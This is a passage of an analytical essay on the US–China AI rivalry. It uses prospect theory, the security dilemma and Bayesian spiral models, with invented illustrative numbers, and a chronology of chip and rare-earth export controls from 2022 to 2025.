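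The first article, from 1988, already pointed to the American example. In it, Qian Xiaojiang described computer systems that helped managers and commanders make decisions, noted how quickly the Americans were developing them, and urged China to "have some sense of urgency". Few readers seem to have shared that urgency, since Chinese interest in the subject stayed minimal until 2015.

Two American events then changed the discussion. In late 2014 Chuck Hagel, the secretary of defence, announced the Third Offset strategy. An "offset" is a technical advantage that makes up for a rival's numbers or proximity. The first offset relied on nuclear weapons, and the second on precision weapons and stealth aircraft. The third relied heavily on AI and autonomous machines, and many Chinese strategists concluded that Washington meant to use it to preserve its military advantage over China and Russia.

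Wang Li, who worked for a state-owned maker of defence electronics, wrote in 2017 that the Americans were trying to widen the gap with potential opponents and that China therefore "urgently needs to catch up". Wang supported this with a variant of an old saying, "Being backward means being under the control of others."

The second event was the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie the following year. Go is an ancient Chinese board game and a favourite metaphor for strategy, so the defeats drew attention far beyond computer science. The most cited and downloaded of the 140 articles was an analysis of how AlphaGo worked and how armies might use it.

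Hu Xiaofeng of the People's Liberation Army's National Defence University explained why AI seemed more urgent than earlier military technology. Hu argued that an army that lags in vehicles and weapons can buy newer ones, and an army that lags in information systems can build them up over time. But with AI, Hu said, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might not leave enough time. Hu also warned against being eager for quick success, even though the argument implies that patient work might not close the gap.

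Ninety of the articles, or 64%, mention the United States, and its name is among the 20 most frequent words, excluding the search terms. Russia, Europe, Japan, Britain, Israel, India, France, Germany and Korea also appear often, but the articles refer to the United States more than to all other countries combined. The words next to its name are mostly about research, the armed forces and what Washington "publishes" or "proposes". The United States was the main benchmark but not the only one, as some writers also judged China to be behind Israel and Russia in the practical use of AI.

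The writers treated the United States as a model as well as a rival. They borrowed American concepts and terms, and many saw two White House reports in 2016 as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy. The State Council's plan appeared nine months later, and foreign analysts noticed its resemblance to the reports. The Lancaster study treats the plan as swift emulation, which is plausible, though the plan also built on Chinese programmes already running.

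According to the study, American accounts of the AI race are mainly about the fear of losing it, while the Chinese articles are, "at least for now", about narrowing the gap. This finding conflicts with the view, common in Washington when most of these articles appeared, that China had already overtaken America. It is based on a reading of the articles, because word counts cannot distinguish a wish to catch up from a wish to lead. The State Council already aimed to lead the world by 2030 when some of the articles came out, so closing the gap may have been the more immediate of two goals.

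The counts also need careful interpretation. The American armed forces publish a great deal about their plans, which makes them easier to cite than Russia's or Israel's. Fifty of the articles do not mention the United States. Engineers and officers who want money for military AI also have a reason to say that China is behind. A few writers urged caution, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned in 2022 that hasty adoption based on a vague idea of AI's prospects could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

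The sample contains only published articles, which may differ from the army's internal assessments and do not state its official position. It covers military subjects, so it cannot establish how economic planners or company founders think. It also ends in 2022, the year of the first sweeping chip controls and of ChatGPT, long before DeepSeek's models gave Chinese writers more reason for confidence. The early end date does have one advantage, because the controls cannot have caused the anxiety in articles that predate them.

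### Is China racing for superintelligence?

The best evidence that Beijing has other priorities is "AI Plus", a policy the State Council issued in August 2025. Its target is for 70% of the country to use AI-powered devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* compares the policy with the American AI Action Plan, issued a month earlier. The American plan refers repeatedly to the race with China, whereas the Chinese document measures China "against itself". The Chinese document does not discuss defence and mentions national security once, compared with 24 times in the American plan.

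This standard differs from the one in the 2017 plan, but it is imprecise. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, points out that the Council did not say how to measure the 70%. Local officials will probably find ways to report success. The targets still give them a reason to put AI into factories, clinics and government offices, where the Council expects it to raise growth and ease the effects of an ageing population.

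Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped draft the policy, said the drafters agreed that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk". This resembles the older fear of backwardness, but Zhou was talking about China's own development and did not mention the gap with America. ChinaTalk cautions that the document shows what the state chose to publish, and that the army and the foreign ministry almost certainly follow the competition with Washington closely.

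Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, has made the fullest case that the race is largely an American idea. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he contrasts China's long-term developmental goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Elsewhere he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this conclusion and largely agree with it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

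One of his co-authors sets out much of the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. AI Plus does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), let alone superintelligence. Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious state effort to build AGI would require. Chinese companies have also had much less money than American ones. Zhipu, one of the better-known laboratories, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Prominent Chinese scientists, including Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, because they think general intelligence needs a body that can act in the world.

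The article also gives reasons to distrust some of the Americans who spread the story. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

China's state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Transformer contrasts this with the American habit of treating AI like a nuclear weapon, whose first owner gains a decisive advantage. The agency's comparison does suggest that Chinese planners care less about who reaches a single breakthrough first, but it is more ambiguous than Transformer allows. China is supposed to have missed the steam and electricity revolutions and suffered a century of weakness as a result, so a Chinese planner can regard AI as a kind of electricity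 and still think the country's future depends on it. That belief leads to an urgent effort to spread AI through the economy, which is what AI Plus prescribes.

Some Chinese companies do have the ambitions that the state documents leave out. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) counts Alibaba and Meta among the established companies that explicitly aim at superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that he wants to build AGI. These ambitions do not amount to a national programme, but the state would not need one if it could later take over or direct a private laboratory that succeeded. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not obviously talk or behave, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

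Beijing's statements in 2026 mostly fit their view. The Five-Year Plan includes "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" in a list with AI agents and robots. Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, noted in DigiChina's forum that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, suggests a tool with many uses more than a humanlike mind, and that the government's work report for the year left it out. Costigan took this to mean that officials consider AGI worth researching but will not stake the country's future on it. The giant computing clusters, if built, could be used either to train frontier models or to run AI for a billion people, since both take a great many chips.

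Beijing also rejects the idea of a race when it speaks to foreigners. In June, Mao Ning said that contest and rivalry should not dominate AI. The domestic plan, which refers to "fierce international competition", is harder to reconcile with this position. Chorzempa found the plan strikingly similar to the American AI Action Plan because both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to speed up its development.

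Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is strong as a claim about superintelligence. Nothing Beijing has published suggests that the state is organised to reach it first, or believes that whoever does will win everything. But the competition as a whole is not an American invention. Transformer itself dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when the State Council announced that China would reach world-leading levels by 2030.

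Most of this evidence comes from before the summer of 2026, when, by Amodei's account, AI systems began to speed up their own development. If Chinese leaders adopted the American view that a small lead could become permanent, Hu Xiaofeng's 2016 warning would give them a reason to change course. Public statements since that summer, such as Guo Jiakun's on AI safety in September and Gao Wen's on regulation in December, do not call for a race to superintelligence.

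## How could two fears of falling short feed each other?

If Beijing judges its progress in AI by its distance from the leader, it falls short as long as the United States is ahead. Washington can fall short even while leading if its officials think the lead should be larger. Psychologists have studied how people take risks when they are below a standard they care about, and international relations scholars have studied how one government's precautions alarm another. Their work suggests how two governments could push each other into a more intense rivalry even if neither set out to harm the other.

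### Gains and losses from a reference point

Expected utility theory, the standard account of risky choice in economics, assumes that people care about where they end up. They weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. People in experiments regularly chose differently, so in 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, in which people judge each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. An employee who expected a $5,000 bonus and gets $3,000 is richer than before but may feel poorer.

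Losses affect people more than gains of the same size, a tendency known as loss aversion. Each additional dollar gained or lost also matters less the further it is from the reference point, so losing $200 feels less than twice as bad as losing $100. This diminishing sensitivity makes most people cautious about gains, since the second $100 adds less pleasure than the first, but more willing to gamble to avoid losses. Someone facing a sure loss of $100 will often prefer an even chance of losing $200 or nothing, because avoiding the first $100 loss matters more to them than losing another $100.

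Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on these tendencies. If x is the size of a gain or loss, its value is:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent, 0.88, produces the diminishing sensitivity, and the 2.25 produces the loss aversion. Both are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure sums. The median student wanted an even chance of winning $202 before accepting an even chance of losing $100. When the chance of a loss was at least 50%, all 25 students mostly preferred the gamble over the sure sum.

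Laboratory choices over small sums are a weak guide to decisions about national power. The political scientist Jack Levy reviewed this and other objections in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* (1997). He described an experiment in which Chinese students could earn three times their normal monthly income in one session. They still gave too much weight to small probabilities, though the larger sums changed some of their attitudes to risk. Levy concluded that the laboratory findings had held up well, and that the more serious doubt was whether they applied to governments.

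People usually measure gains and losses from their current position, but a goal can also be the reference point. *Goals as reference points* (Heath, Larrick and Wu, 1999) found that goals produce loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity. One of its problems, retold by Collins in *Reference dependence*, concerns Sally and Trish, who usually do 25 sit-ups. One day each sets a higher goal, and both stop, exhausted, after the same number, which is more than Sally's goal but less than Trish's. Trish, unlike Sally, has a loss to regret, even though she did better than usual. A country whose AI improves every year can be in Trish's position if its goal is to match a leader that is also improving.

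### One lead, two shortfalls

Suppose American AI is six months ahead of Chinese AI, Washington's reference point is a 12-month lead, and Beijing's is parity (these figures are invented). Each government is then six months short of its reference point, and the value function gives each a loss of 2.25 × 6^0.88, or about 10.9.

| American lead | Value to Washington | Value to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
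| 0 months | −20.0 | 0 |
| 6 months | −10.9 | −10.9 |
| 12 months | 0 | −20.0 |

No lead satisfies both governments. For any lead between parity and 12 months, their shortfalls add up to 12 months, so each month taken off one government's shortfall is added to the other's.

If Washington were offered a gamble with an even chance of a 12-month lead or no lead, the gamble's value would be half of −20.0, or about −10.0, which is better than the certain −10.9. Beijing would accept the same gamble for the same reason, although only one of them can win. For each government, the first six months of shortfall lower the value by 10.9 and the next six by only about 9 more, so each has more to gain from success than to lose from failure.

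The preference is slight, since each government would take the gamble only if the chance of success were at least 46%. Loss aversion doesn't affect this threshold, because its factor of 2.25 multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The calculation leaves out Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people underweight moderate and high probabilities. They estimate that people give a 50% chance of a loss a weight of only about 0.45. With that correction, each government would accept a chance of success as low as 36%.

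AI policy involves gambles of this kind. Sweeping American chip controls might cripple Chinese laboratories, or they might speed up the Chinese chip industry and leave the United States with less influence. When Beijing limits purchases from Nvidia, Chinese suppliers may catch up, or Chinese laboratories may fall further behind because they lack chips.

The example assumes that both governments know the lead is six months. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise, so different parties will probably judge the balance of power differently. If Washington cautiously put the lead at four months while Beijing put it at eight, each would think itself eight months short, and each side's loss would rise from 10.9 to 14.0.

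The assumed reference points may also be too modest. A 12-month lead is attainable, but no actual lead would satisfy Jake Sullivan's demand for the largest one possible. Beijing might want to lead in some fields rather than just catch up. Either of these higher goals would widen the gap between what the two governments want.

### If both accepted the present lead

The result changes if both governments treat the present six-month American lead as normal, so that neither is falling short, even though the possible outcomes and their probabilities are the same as in the first case. For Washington, a 12-month lead would then be a gain of six months, worth 4.8, and parity would be a loss of six months, worth −10.9. The even gamble now has a value of about −3.0, so Washington refuses it, and so does Beijing. Each would want a 69% chance of success before accepting, up from 46%.

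Levy concluded that people are biased towards their reference point rather than towards the status quo. This bias is stabilising when the two coincide, but it encourages people to move away from the status quo when they differ.

Even a shared reference point has drawbacks. Levy discusses "concession aversion", the tendency of bargainers to count what they give up as a loss and what they receive as a gain. With the 1992 figures, a government giving up one month of its position would want something worth about two and a half months in return. If both governments demanded that much, they would find it hard to agree on a trade, even though neither wanted to race.

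The shared reference point may also not last. People adjust to gains almost at once and to losses slowly, according to experiments that Levy cites along with earlier work by the international relations scholar Robert Jervis. If the American lead shrank from six months to four, Beijing would soon regard four as normal and feel a return to six as a loss, while Washington would still think of six as its due. Their standards, which were compatible at first, would then differ by two months.

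Accepting the present American lead would also be a lot to ask of Beijing, because it would lock in that advantage. Xin Qiang warned that AI rules might have the same effect.

### The security dilemma

A government can alarm another without feeling that it has fallen short. Scholars call it a "security dilemma" when one state's efforts to feel safer make another feel less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with life inside a country, where people can bar their windows or avoid dark streets without worrying anyone except criminals. States have fewer harmless precautions and no higher authority to protect them.

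Jervis's main example is the naval rivalry before the First World War. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while Britain could not reach Berlin however strong its fleet was. Jervis called the British position half right. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British often overlooked that their own navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade in any quarrel.

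American officials can make a similar mistake about chips. A licence requirement involves no military force, so it looks defensive to the people who write it. But a Chinese company that relies on American chips sees the power to refuse a licence as a means of coercion, whether or not Washington intends to use it that way. Beijing's control over rare earths puts American manufacturers in a comparable position.

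Jervis used Rousseau's stag hunt to show why two such governments might still fail to cooperate. Hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post, but each can also leave and catch a rabbit alone. Although they all prefer the stag, a hunter who stays while another leaves gets nothing, so one who doubts the others may take the rabbit.

Suppose we apply Jervis's ranking to AI and give each outcome a rough score. Mutual restraint scores 4, racing while the rival holds back scores 3, both sides racing scores 2, and holding back while the rival races scores 1. If p is the probability that the rival will hold back, restraint has an expected score of 4p + 1(1 − p) and racing has an expected score of 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is the better choice if p is above one half.

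That threshold depends heavily on how bad it would be to hold back alone. If a government scores that outcome at −10 instead of 1, it needs to be more than 92% sure that its rival will hold back before it will do so itself. Jervis's example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Trump's belief that "whoever wins AI wins" raises the threshold in much the same way, as does Hu Xiaofeng's warning that an army which fails to catch up in AI may never do so.

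Jervis stressed that decision makers act on the vulnerability they feel, which may differ from their actual vulnerability. A government that already sees itself as six months short of its reference point will probably judge a further slip more harshly than one that regards its present position as normal, and will therefore demand more trust before it holds back.

Officials can also fail to consider restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on a proposed railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and favoured building without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

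### How suspicion grows

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two models of conflict that lead to opposite advice. In the spiral model, each state knows that its own measures are defensive and assumes that the other knows it too. It therefore reads the other's reaction as hostile and responds with further measures, so firmness confirms the other's fears and makes the conflict worse. In the deterrence model, one state is expansionist and treats concessions as weakness, so conciliation makes the conflict worse. Supporters of the spiral model tend to cite 1914, and supporters of the deterrence model the 1930s. A government can choose between the models only by judging what the other side wants, and each new measure changes that judgement.

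Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Beijing gives even odds that Washington aims to block China's development. It thinks a Washington with that aim would impose chip controls with probability 0.9. A Washington without it might impose them too, because it worries about the Chinese military, so Beijing puts that probability at 0.6. When the controls arrive, Beijing should revise its estimate by Bayes' rule:

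(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

A state's suspicion can rise from 50% to 60% even though it has made no mistake. Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) gives the general argument. Kydd used a mathematical model of an arms race to show that escalation can rationally provoke fear, without the psychological bias that many scholars had used to explain growing suspicion. If hostile states build more weapons than peaceful ones, building weapons is evidence of hostility, even when the builder is peaceful.

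Bias makes the increase much larger. Suppose Beijing overlooks how its own conduct alarms Washington, including its policy of military-civil fusion. It then sees little innocent reason for controls, and puts the second probability at 0.2 instead of 0.6:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

The evidence is the same, but Beijing now puts the chance of hostility above 80%. If a second round of controls counted as new evidence of the same strength, it would raise the careful estimate to 69% and the biased one to 95%. Later rounds should usually count for less, because even a government with narrow aims will close loopholes in its first rules.

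In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky distinguish three problems that people often confuse. Mistrust is uncertainty about what kind of opponent one faces, such as Beijing's even odds in this example. Misperception is an unreliable view of what the opponent has done. Misunderstanding is being wrong about how the other side sees one's actions. In their example, Athens builds up its navy to affirm the status quo and believes Sparta sees it that way, but Sparta sees aggression. Beijing's 0.2 is a misunderstanding in this sense. Better intelligence about American intentions would reduce the mistrust, but to correct the 0.2, Beijing would have to understand how its own actions look to Washington.

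Washington can go through the same steps. Suppose it gives even odds that Beijing wants advanced AI to overturn American power rather than merely to be secure. It thinks a state-led drive for self-reliance in chips is 90% likely in the first case and 60% likely in the second, since any government that could lose its supply of chips has reason to make its own. Seeing the drive raises Washington's suspicion from 50% to 60%. If American officials forget that their own controls gave Beijing this reason, and put the second figure at 20%, their suspicion rises to 82%.

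The two calculations can feed each other, because Beijing treats Washington's controls as evidence of hostility, and Washington treats Beijing's response the same way. Both governments could reach 82% even if neither had the aim that the other suspected. In the stag hunt, if a hostile rival would certainly race and a peaceful one would hold back, a government that is 60% sure its rival is hostile sees only a 40% chance of restraint, which is below the 50% it needs to hold back itself. Careful reasoning is therefore enough to start the race in this example, and bias makes each side more certain that it was right to join.

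If Washington had imposed no controls, Beijing should have lowered its estimate of the chance that Washington was hostile from 50% to 20%, because it assumed that a hostile Washington would hold back only one time in ten and a peaceful one four times in ten. Kydd's article also examines when states that only want security can refrain from building in order to reduce fear. In a later book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), he argues that gestures can reassure even a suspicious rival if they require sacrifices a hostile state would not make. A pause of a few weeks would persuade few people in Beijing, since a hostile Washington could easily do the same. Offensive realists, who are more pessimistic, reply that governments can almost never be confident about others' intentions and must prepare for the worst.

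A government that expects its position to get worse may be especially dangerous. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis argued that military optimism is most dangerous when a country is also pessimistic about diplomacy. A leader who thinks their country is ahead now but will soon lose its advantage, and who doubts that talks will help, has a reason to act early.

### Is losing a lead like failing to reach one?

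The United States has a lead it could lose, while China may fail to gain one. This difference is missing from the worked example, which treats the two governments as mirror images. In ordinary language, only the American outcome would be called a loss, and much of the research concerns people and states protecting something they hold. Levy's first hypothesis is that leaders take more risks to maintain their country's position than to improve it.

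The evidence about great powers fits the American side better. *Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* examined 100 trade disputes that Washington had started under Section 301 of American trade law, and found that American policymakers were more resolute when trying to prevent a loss than when pursuing a gain. Taliaferro (2004) argued in *Power Politics and the Balance of Risk* that great powers launch risky interventions in regions that do not threaten their own territory because their leaders are averse to losing relative power, status or prestige. He also argued that leaders often persist when the costs mount. An official who fears for American primacy in AI would behave similarly.

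The argument applies to China only if falling short of a goal feels like losing a possession. The experiments on goals support this for individuals, and Chinese plans and military writing show that many officials measure the country against the leading country. But a frustrated pursuer could also be driven by something other than fear of loss. *Reference Point Theory* (Mellers and Yin, 2023) reports three studies in which people who felt good about their reference point were often loss averse, while people who felt bad about it often sought gains. If both governments use the current American lead as their reference point, a fairly content Washington would defend it and a discontented Beijing would take risks to change it.

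In the worked example with two shortfalls, both governments would reject a freeze at the present lead. In Mellers and Yin's version, Washington might welcome a freeze, and only Beijing would object. American opposition to a freeze would therefore support the two-shortfall account, unless Washington objected only because it doubted that it could check Chinese compliance.

The loss-aversion coefficient also varies between people. In *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) measured people's attitudes to gains and losses in experiments on work and on exchanging goods. The differences were large, and the results were evidence against universal loss aversion. A median from American students in the early 1990s may be a poor estimate for the few people who decide AI policy in Beijing or Washington.

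### Can governments have a reference point?

Even if every official were loss averse, prospect theory would not explain how their preferences combine into a decision, which Levy considers one of its most serious gaps. Groups can become bolder or more cautious than their members would be alone. Levy warns against inventing a collective reference point for a whole government, but he thinks the theory works reasonably well where one person dominates, as in Stalin's Soviet Union or Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Xi's China is closer to one-person rule than the United States, where the Commerce Department, the Treasury and Congress have disagreed over chips.

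Domestic politics may also make policy loss-averse. If voters punish failure more than they reward success, even a president who is personally indifferent to losses will avoid presiding over one. The same could apply to a party that has told its people for decades that backwardness brings humiliation.

A government may also judge itself by several standards at once. *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (Higgins, Kanze and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence that people can use more than one reference point at a time, and that the status quo is not always neutral. China can succeed by the domestic standard of AI Plus without narrowing the American lead. Which standard guides a decision may depend on whether the planning agency or the army makes it.

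### The danger of explaining anything

Prospect theory can fit almost any behaviour if its reference point can be moved. Levy illustrates the problem with Saddam's refusal to leave Kuwait in 1990. Saddam may have quickly come to regard Kuwait as his own, so that withdrawal counted as a loss and he took great risks to avoid it. Or he may have kept the pre-war position as his reference point, found it unacceptable and thought the risks of war tolerable. Both accounts fit his decision to stay, so prospect theory doesn't help explain it without separate evidence of how he saw the choice.

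In AI, some of the evidence about reference points predates the behaviour it might explain. In 2017, five years before the first sweeping chip controls, the State Council set a goal of reaching world-leading levels. Sullivan called for the largest possible lead three weeks before the controls. Using these earlier statements guards against choosing a reference point afterwards to fit the facts. However, neither the State Council nor Sullivan gave a number of months or said what they would give up for a larger lead.

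Leaders can also adopt a frame because it helps them win an argument. Levy notes that someone who already favours a policy may describe the alternative as a loss to persuade colleagues, whereas the theory assumes that the frame comes first and shapes the preference. Companies and laboratories in both countries that want state money have the same incentive.

Ordinary expected utility theory can explain the same gambles if a large lead is worth much more than a small one. Suppose officials believe a 12-month lead would let their country dominate the technology, and they score that lead at 100, a six-month lead at 40 and parity at 0. An even gamble between a 12-month lead and parity is then worth 50, more than a certain six-month lead. The officials would take the gamble because they believe a large enough lead brings dominance, as many people in Washington do, and the explanation requires no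 reference point or loss aversion. Levy argued in earlier work that anyone who uses prospect theory must show that it explains a decision better than such a calculation, and nobody can show that from the existence of a race alone.

The belief-updating part of the argument does not depend on prospect theory. Beijing's suspicion would rise after a round of controls no matter what reference point Beijing used. If the psychology turned out to be wrong, the two governments could still alarm each other, though they would have less reason to gamble.

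### Blocked status and lost trade

Other theories explain a rising power's hostility without shortfalls or spirals. Steven Ward, in *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* (2017), argues that rising states can turn against the international order when they believe others will never grant them the status they deserve. That belief strengthens hardliners at home, who can say moderation has brought only insults. One of his cases is Japan. Western powers refused to write racial equality into the League of Nations Covenant in 1919, and the United States barred Japanese immigrants in 1924. Japan left the League in the 1930s and rejected the naval treaties that had limited its fleet.

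Ward distinguishes a state that wants more within the existing order from one that rejects the order itself. Catching up may not satisfy the second kind of state. It also wants others to acknowledge that it has caught up, and it resents rules that seem to keep it permanently below them. On Ward's account, American officials who speak of "unchallenged" dominance, or boast of selling China their fourth-best chip, would do harm even if the policy were mild.

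Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that states which depend on foreign goods have good reason to keep the peace as long as they expect to go on receiving them. If a state expects to be cut off, its dependence becomes a weakness, and it may take costly or aggressive steps to secure its own supply. Copeland's best-known case is also Japan, which relied on American oil and went to war in 1941 after Washington stopped the supply.

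A small calculation shows how this differs from prospect theory. Suppose continued access to American chips is worth 10 to China, a sudden cutoff after relying on them is worth −20, and building a domestic supply is worth −2 overall. If q is the probability that access will continue, relying on American chips is worth 10q − 20(1 − q). At q = 0.9 that comes to 7, so China should buy. At q = 0.5 it comes to −5, which is worse than the −2 from self-reliance. Self-reliance is better whenever q is below 0.6, so enough doubt about the supply would lead Beijing to choose it even without loss aversion.

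The three explanations lead to different expectations about what would calm Beijing, and how it would treat an offer of good but second-best chips.

| Explanation | What troubles Beijing | What would calm it | Response to second-best chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall from a reference point | The distance to the leader | A smaller gap, or a lower standard | Buy them if they narrow the gap |
| Ward: blocked status | A barrier to equal standing that seems permanent | Recognition as an equal | Resent the offer, especially if it is condescending |
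| Copeland: expected loss of trade | The prospect of being cut off | Believable promises of future supply | Buy few while the supply looks unreliable |

Beijing's limits on the H200 fit Copeland's theory best, and the reported anger at Howard Lutnick fits Ward's. Neither rules out the shortfall account, since a government may refuse foreign chips now because it expects to close the gap sooner with its own.

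Ward's argument and Copeland's trade argument both explain China's behaviour better than America's. The United States has the highest standing in AI, and it doesn't buy its advanced chips from China, though it does need Chinese rare earths. Copeland's earlier book, *The Origins of Major War* (2000), fits Washington better. It argues that dominant states which fear a deep decline are the most likely to start major wars, because they expect to be weaker later. Rendall and colleagues cite the book for the historical pattern of states going to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

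They doubt that an AI race would lead to war soon. Many policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, destroying a rival's AI programme might not be feasible, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they think either government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

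## Does the record from 2022 to 2026 show a spiral?

Between October 2022 and November 2026 the United States and China repeatedly restricted each other's access to chips, minerals and software. These alternating measures do not by themselves show a spiral, because a spiral involves misunderstanding. Rivals can also respond to each other's moves without misunderstanding them, as two shops do in a price war.

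In Jervis's spiral model, each government acts out of fear of the other's last move, so believable reassurance should lower the tension. Evidence against a spiral would include a government keeping to its course whatever the other did, which would suggest a fixed aim. It would also include officials giving up a measure as soon as they got something in return, which looks like bargaining, or measures whose timing followed a domestic political dispute. The governments' stated reasons are only a starting point, because both nearly always cite national security.

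### Chips and minerals, 2022 to 2024

China's first responses to the chip controls were limited. It complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and in May 2023 its internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. China then turned to gallium and germanium, minerals used in chips, radar and fibre optics. It produces nearly all the world's gallium.

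| Date | Measure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Oct 2022 | US requires licences for advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Chinese military use, including weapons of mass destruction |
| 3 Jul 2023 | China announces licences for gallium and germanium | National security and interests |
| 17 Oct 2023 | US extends its controls to slower chips | Closing loopholes in the 2022 rules |
| 20 Oct 2023 | China announces licences for more kinds of graphite | National security and interests |
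| 15 Aug 2024 | China announces licences for antimony | National security and non-proliferation |
| 2 Dec 2024 | US controls high-bandwidth memory and lists 140 entities | Slowing military-relevant AI and impairing Chinese chipmaking |
| 3 Dec 2024 | China bans sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | National security and non-proliferation |

The timing of China's export controls suggests retaliation more clearly than its stated reasons do. China announced the gallium controls three days after the Dutch government, under American pressure, published its own controls on chipmaking machines. The graphite announcement also came three days after new chip controls, and the ban of December 2024 came one day after. China's commerce ministry said in 2023 that it was not targeting any country, but Wei Jianguo, a former vice minister of commerce, called the gallium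 controls "just a start".

A background paper by SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes China's use of export controls since 2020 as retaliatory and coercive. It also finds that behind them was a fear people in China were discussing in 2019, three years before the American chip rules, that foreigners would use Chinese rare earths to make products "then used to contain and suppress China's development". Concern about containment therefore shaped how people in China thought about the country's own exports as well as American ones.

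But Beijing has also used export controls in disputes that were not about American chips. In January 2026, after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, made remarks about Taiwan, China banned exports of all dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to Japanese military users. SIPRI also reports that China listed seven European entities over arms sales to Taiwan. So China may not need to be frightened to use export controls in the dispute over chips.

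The American side fits a spiral less well, because American officials were reacting much more to Chinese technology than to Chinese countermeasures. BIS extended its rules in October 2023 to cover Nvidia's redesigned chips, and would have had the same reason to do so if China had never restricted gallium exports. The December 2024 rule cut off memory and tools that China's chip industry still needed.

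### A truce that each side thought the other broke

The most detailed Chinese account of 2025 is by Cui Fan, a trade law specialist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* translates his long blog post, which sets out the year's measures almost day by day. Cui sits on an expert group that advises the commerce ministry, and he argues the ministry's case. But his chronology is precise, and he concedes points that the ministry usually leaves out.

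On 2 April 2025 Trump announced a 34% tariff on Chinese goods. Two days later China matched it and began to require licences for seven rare earths, metals used in products such as magnets and lasers. After further rounds of retaliation, negotiators in Geneva agreed to cancel most of the new tariffs, and China promised to suspend or cancel its other countermeasures. They published the agreement on 12 May. The next day BIS issued its warning about Huawei's Ascend chips. Beijing regarded the warning as a breach of the spirit of the Geneva agreement.

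Washington also objected to China's slow licensing of rare earths. In late May it blocked shipments of ethane, told three makers of chip design software to stop supplying China, and paused licences for sales to COMAC, the Chinese state aircraft manufacturer. Cui cites foreign press reports that these steps were meant to press China on rare earths. The presidents spoke on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London a few days later. China agreed there to approve qualified applications for rare earths, and the United States agreed to lift a series of restrictions.

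Cui thinks London mattered because Washington had always insisted that export controls were a matter of national security and not negotiable. Once it had traded some of them away, officials in Beijing had reason to conclude that rare earths worked as leverage and that security had not been the whole reason for the controls. The May measures look like bargaining, since Washington imposed them to get a concession and removed them when it got one.

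According to Geopolitechs' translation of Cui, over the summer Beijing stopped hoping that Washington would loosen its controls and began to worry more about the security of American chips and the fate of Chinese chipmakers. One cause he lists is a letter of 25 August from John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China. Moolenaar proposed selling China only chips slightly better than the best it could make, and holding its total computing power below 10% of America's. Cui also lists a bill to put tracking into exported chips.

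American policy was not settled either. Cui reports the disputes in Congress accurately, but he still treats the proposals as signals of where Washington was going. Suspicion can grow this way without any new measure. A congressman's letter takes little effort to write and commits nobody else, but a reader who already expects hostility will give it weight.

### From Madrid to 9 October 2025

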